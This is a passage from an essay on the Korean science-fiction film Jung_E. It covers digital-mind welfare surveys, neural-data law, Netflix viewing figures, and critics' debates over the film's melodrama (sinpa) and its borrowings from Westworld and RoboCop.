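Trần and colleagues see emotion as the one part of a person that companies cannot fully control. The film seems less hopeful to me. Jung-yi goes to war out of love for her daughter, and concern for the child also helps Kronoid get the family's signature. Sang-hoon then tries to exploit that love through torture, without recognizing it as love. Seo-hyun solves this by removing most of it.

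Caviola and Saad's survey suggests that Kronoid's incentives are realistic. Participants expected companies to create more digital minds than governments or universities would in the first decade. Those who feared that these minds would have bad lives mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training and designers who ignore welfare. Others expected developers to design them to be happy, and opinion overall leaned slightly towards good lives. Participants also thought the public would greatly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish, and that support for full civil rights would remain limited, in which case a company like Kronoid would face little pressure from its customers.

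Existing law protects the person whose brain is recorded much better than it would protect a copy. The European Union's data protection law lets living people withdraw their consent and, in many cases, have their data deleted. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data from a former senator's brain. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Jung-yi's guardian might therefore be able to get her recording deleted today, but a Jung_E could not bring a case of her own. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's courts to recognize an AI as a legal person, and those courts would probably treat a Type A copy as property too. None of these laws settles who would own a copied mind. In a distantly related case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*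 (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a patient did not own the cells that his doctors had removed and turned into a valuable cell line.

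## How critics, audiences and scholars received the film

### Viewing figures and scores

*Jung_E* came out on a Friday, just before the Lunar New Year holiday in South Korea, and viewers watched 19.3 million hours of it by the end of that Sunday. It ranked first among non-English films in Netflix's *Top 10 Week of January 16* (2023), which covers 16 to 22 January. The Indian spy thriller *Mission Majnu* came second with 8.94 million hours. Aju Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported that *Jung_E* reached the top ten in 80 countries, including Germany, Spain and Taiwan.

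Counting hours favours long films, so Durand (2023), in *Netflix Top 10 Report*, divided the total hours viewed by the running time. The result was equivalent to 11.7 million complete viewings, then the second-best opening weekend for a South Korean film on Netflix, behind the action film *Carter*. A week later the Norwegian war film *Narvik* took first place with almost 38 million hours, but *Jung_E* remained in the chart, according to Netflix's *Top 10 Week of January 23* (2023).

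Critics were lukewarm. Metacritic, which calculates a weighted average of reviewers' scores, had the film at 53 out of 100 in late January 2023, from five reviews. By March 2026, Metacritic's *JUNG_E Critic Reviews* listed six reviews and a score of 52. Polygon gave the film the highest score, 70, and Movie Nation the lowest, 38, while the other four gave it 50 or 60. On Rotten Tomatoes, 50% of reviews were positive both in January 2023, from 24 reviews, and in June 2026, from 32. The Metacritic scores suggest that most critics found the film middling, rather than half loving it and half hating it.

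The film's audience score on Rotten Tomatoes was 52%, based on more than a hundred ratings, a tiny sample of its viewers. One viewer gave the film five stars and said the company's treatment of the copies was uncomfortable because it seemed so realistic. Another gave it two and a half and could not believe scientists would run the same simulation for years without getting past it.

### What Yeon does with the premise

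Most critics who disliked the film complain that Yeon does little with an interesting premise. James Marsh gave it two stars out of five in *Netflix movie review*, for the South China Morning Post. According to the summary above his review, the film deals only lightly with science and the future, "falling back on grief, betrayal and identity instead". Identity is an odd inclusion, because it is one of the main questions mind uploading raises.

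In *Jung_E has little brain power and even less soul*, Eric Francisco of Inverse saw promise in the scene where Seo-hyun learns about the three contracts, which he called "comically awful", but thought Yeon then neglected class in favour of mourning. He has a point. None of the main characters lives under Type B, so viewers don't find out what it is like to have some human rights and not others. The reviewer for Channel24, a South African site, also wanted the film to leave the laboratory and show how ordinary people live in "a society that sells identities on the cheap".

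Other critics thought better of this material. In *Netflix's Jung_E adds heart to a story about AI brains* (The Verge), Andrew Webster found "some fascinating ideas about class and technology", though he thought the film stood out mostly for its personal story. Kate Sánchez of But Why Tho?, who gave it 7.5 out of 10, defended its narrow focus. Seo-hyun does not try to bring down the whole system, and Sánchez suggested that this may be the point of the film, because Seo-hyun is the only person who will care what the company does to her mother, Jung-yi. The escape fits this reading, since Seo-hyun saves one android and deletes one recording while the contracts stay in force for everyone else.

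Clement Tyler Obropta of Film Inquiry thought Yeon had plenty of ideas but said very little about any of them. He also mocked the film's moral, that it is wrong to keep human clones as combat drones or sex robots, as too obvious to need stating. The moral is obvious if the copies are people, but Kronoid's staff don't treat them as people, and a real company might not either. The plot also raises harder questions, such as whether Seo-hyun may delete another person's memories for that person's own good. Obropta's first criticism is partly right, because the characters hardly discuss these questions.

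Brian Tallerico of RogerEbert.com, who gave the film two stars out of four, made what sounds like the opposite complaint. Rotten Tomatoes quotes him as saying that too much of it is "content to discuss its themes" instead of embedding them in an interesting story. Both complaints can be true, because a lot of the talk is background. Manfred Selzer of AsianMovieWeb pointed out that the film opens with a long explanation of the war and then repeats it in a presentation. Sorg and Pearce (2023), in *RoboMom*, their discussion for the science-fiction magazine Locus, called the background "fairly unnecessary". Reviewers do not seem to have remembered it well, either. Sorg and Pearce said the war lasted 80 years instead of 40, perhaps thinking of the eighty shelters, and Marsh called it "intergalactic", although the shelters are all closer to Earth than the Moon's orbit.

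The columnist in the Asia Business Daily, the English edition of Asia Economy, made the related point that the film shows hardly any of the war, and that the laboratory is so relaxed that nobody there seems to need a new weapon urgently.

### Too much feeling or too little

Some critics thought the story of the mother and daughter saved the film. In NME's *'JUNG_E' review* (2023), Hidzir Junaini wrote that Yeon adds nothing new to the debate about AI but "more than makes up for it" with a heartbreaking human story. Rohan Naahar of The Indian Express, whose review also appears as Vocal's *Jung-E movie review*, praised how Yeon combines "slick genre thrills with earnest sentimentality" but criticized his exposition. In Empire's *JUNG–E Review*, Al Horner liked the emotional drama and the action but found the pacing uneven. All three critics gave the film three stars out of five.

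Obropta wrote that the film "neglects its soul" in favour of smashing robots. He wanted more feeling, unlike the critics who thought sentiment had crowded out the ideas. He described Kang Soo-yeon as full of intelligence and heart but "trapped inside a statue", and wished that Yeon shared Seo-hyun's obsession with her mother. Selzer called *Jung_E* an emotional story that is "shockingly unemotional", apart from a few overdramatic scenes that seem out of place. Channel24's reviewer thought Kang had made Seo-hyun so detached that the audience stopped caring about her.

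Some reviewers found the film melodramatic, while others found it cold. Yeon's directing probably explains much of this difference. According to the Asia Business Daily, he told his actors to hold back their emotions until the climax. This suits Seo-hyun, who has to watch at work as copies of her mother are shot, and must hide her feelings from her colleagues. But a viewer who has felt little for an hour may find the tears at the end excessive, as Selzer did.

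Critics disagreed even more about Ryu Kyung-soo as Sang-hoon. Francisco called his performance "delicious" and Sánchez also praised it, but Channel24's reviewer found the character obnoxious and Obropta tired of the jokes and shouting. Some of the irritation must be deliberate, since Sang-hoon is a copy of a man who also jokes at the wrong moments. Kim Hyun-joo received the best reviews, with praise even from Obropta, Francisco and Channel24's reviewer, who all disliked the film.

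### Blade Runner, RoboCop and Westworld

Many reviewers found the film derivative. NME listed *Universal Soldier*, *RoboCop*, *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner* and *Westworld* as sources. It's A Stampede! (2023) gave the film three stars out of five and liked its treatment of mortality, but thought *Blade Runner*, *RoboCop* and *I, Robot* worked a little better. Selzer called it a rehash of *I, Robot* and *Elysium*, and Obropta thought *I, Robot* had covered the same ideas more thoroughly.

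The comparison with *RoboCop* (1987) is close, since in that film a company rebuilds a murdered police officer as its own product, and he begins to remember his wife and son. *Blade Runner* has Rachael, an artificial woman who carries another woman's memories and thinks she is human, much as Sang-hoon thinks he is. But each of these characters exists only once, while Kronoid can make as many copies of Jung_E as it likes. Most of the questions about branching, and about whether it matters if one copy dies, arise because of those copies.

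*Westworld* is a stronger challenge to Yeon's originality. In a 2018 episode of the television series, a businessman named William tests well over a hundred copies of his dead father-in-law, James Delos. Each copy wakes up believing that this is the first time, breaks down, and is burned along with the room so that the company can start again. Kronoid's laboratory is very similar, and a relative of the original is in charge there too. Yeon's main additions are the price list and Seo-hyun's decision to set a copy free. William gives up on the copies and leaves the last one to deteriorate.

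Seo Euis-seok's 2023 article on AI characters in Korean science-fiction films treats them as "otherized", meaning that the films present them as outsiders, different in kind from humans. In *Jung_E* the clearest example is the police robots, which Jung_E can destroy without troubling the audience. Sang-hoon is a less simple case, because he despises androids but is one himself. The audience sympathizes with Jung_E, but because she has a human mind and a mother's love. An android with neither would probably remain an outsider, and even Jung_E ends the film alone on a mountain.

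### Sinpa

Many of these critics were arguing about a kind of story that Koreans call *sinpa*, or "new school". The term came to Korea in the early twentieth century from a Japanese style of theatre that was new compared with kabuki, and it became attached to stories of sacrifice and separated families, first on stage and then in the cinema. As tastes changed, it came to suggest something old-fashioned and tacky. Koreans now often use it to complain that a film is too obviously meant to make them cry.

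The Asia Business Daily column makes this sort of complaint, though its English version doesn't use the word. It describes the story as melodrama in a loose shell of science fiction, citing the yellow region as an example. The columnist sees the same habit in *Alienoid* (2022), where a girl's desperate feelings help turn a duel and a character announces that the probability of winning has risen from 2% to 4%. The columnist blames writers and directors who know little about technology and fear that experts would upset their plots.

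Kim Gong-suk's 2025 paper, *Sinpa in K-Content on Netflix*, focuses on *Jung_E*. Kim has also written, with Jeon Young-jin, about *Space Sweepers* (2021), an earlier Korean science-fiction film on Netflix in which the crew of a scrap-collecting spaceship become a kind of family. In *Korean Sentiments in the Narrative of the Netflix Film Space Sweepers*, Jeon and Kim argue that sentiment cannot succeed independently of the story, and that a film is more likely to succeed when the two are closely woven together.

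*Jung_E* does fairly well by this standard, because there would be no plot without Jung-yi's love for her daughter. The columnist would see the yellow region as melodrama taking over the science, while Jeon and Kim would see it as good construction. But a feeling can be essential to a plot and still fail to move viewers, as it failed to move Selzer.

Jeon Young-don (2022), in an article on *sinpa* and *Squid Game*, considers whether this style could help Korean productions abroad. Producers used to think they had to adapt their work to the tastes of each foreign market. Jeon argues that people now easily come across work made for other countries' audiences and watch whatever appeals to them. The opening weekend of *Jung_E* is only weak evidence for this, because many people probably watched it because of *Train to Busan*, and the viewing figures don't measure whether they liked the sentiment.

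### Judging a melodrama as science fiction

Yeon set out to make a melodrama, but he does not use this as a defence against critics who wanted something else. In the Asia Business Daily he recalled getting chills while filming the scene in *Train to Busan* where a little girl begs her father not to go. He then began to study melodrama, a style he had previously disliked. When critics attacked the films he made that way, he blamed "poor directing" rather than melodrama. He also meant *Jung_E* to ask whether only humans have humanity, so critics who wanted more on that subject were judging it by one of his own aims.

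The demand for better science is less convincing. The columnist offers *Interstellar* (2014) as a model. Its co-writer Jonathan Nolan sat in on physics classes at the California Institute of Technology for four years, and the physicist Kip Thorne was an adviser. But even with this preparation, the film depends on a melodramatic story about a parent's love for a daughter. Inside a black hole, the hero uses his bond with her to find the right moment in her childhood and send her the data she needs. Few people think the film would be better without the melodrama.

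Francisco's best objection holds even if *Jung_E* is only a melodrama. He found Jung_E far more interesting than Seo-hyun and asked, "This should be her movie, so why isn't it?" It isn't partly because Yeon made the film with Kang in mind. Jung_E's side of the story would also be hard to tell, since every copy starts afresh. In *Source Code* (2011), a gravely injured soldier whom the army keeps barely alive repeatedly relives the last eight minutes before a train explosion. That film gets around a similar difficulty by letting him remember each attempt, so the audience can follow him as he works out what the army has done to him.

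Selzer noticed that Seo-hyun and her mother hardly interact, which weakens the farewell on the train. Yeon could have given one copy of Jung_E more time.
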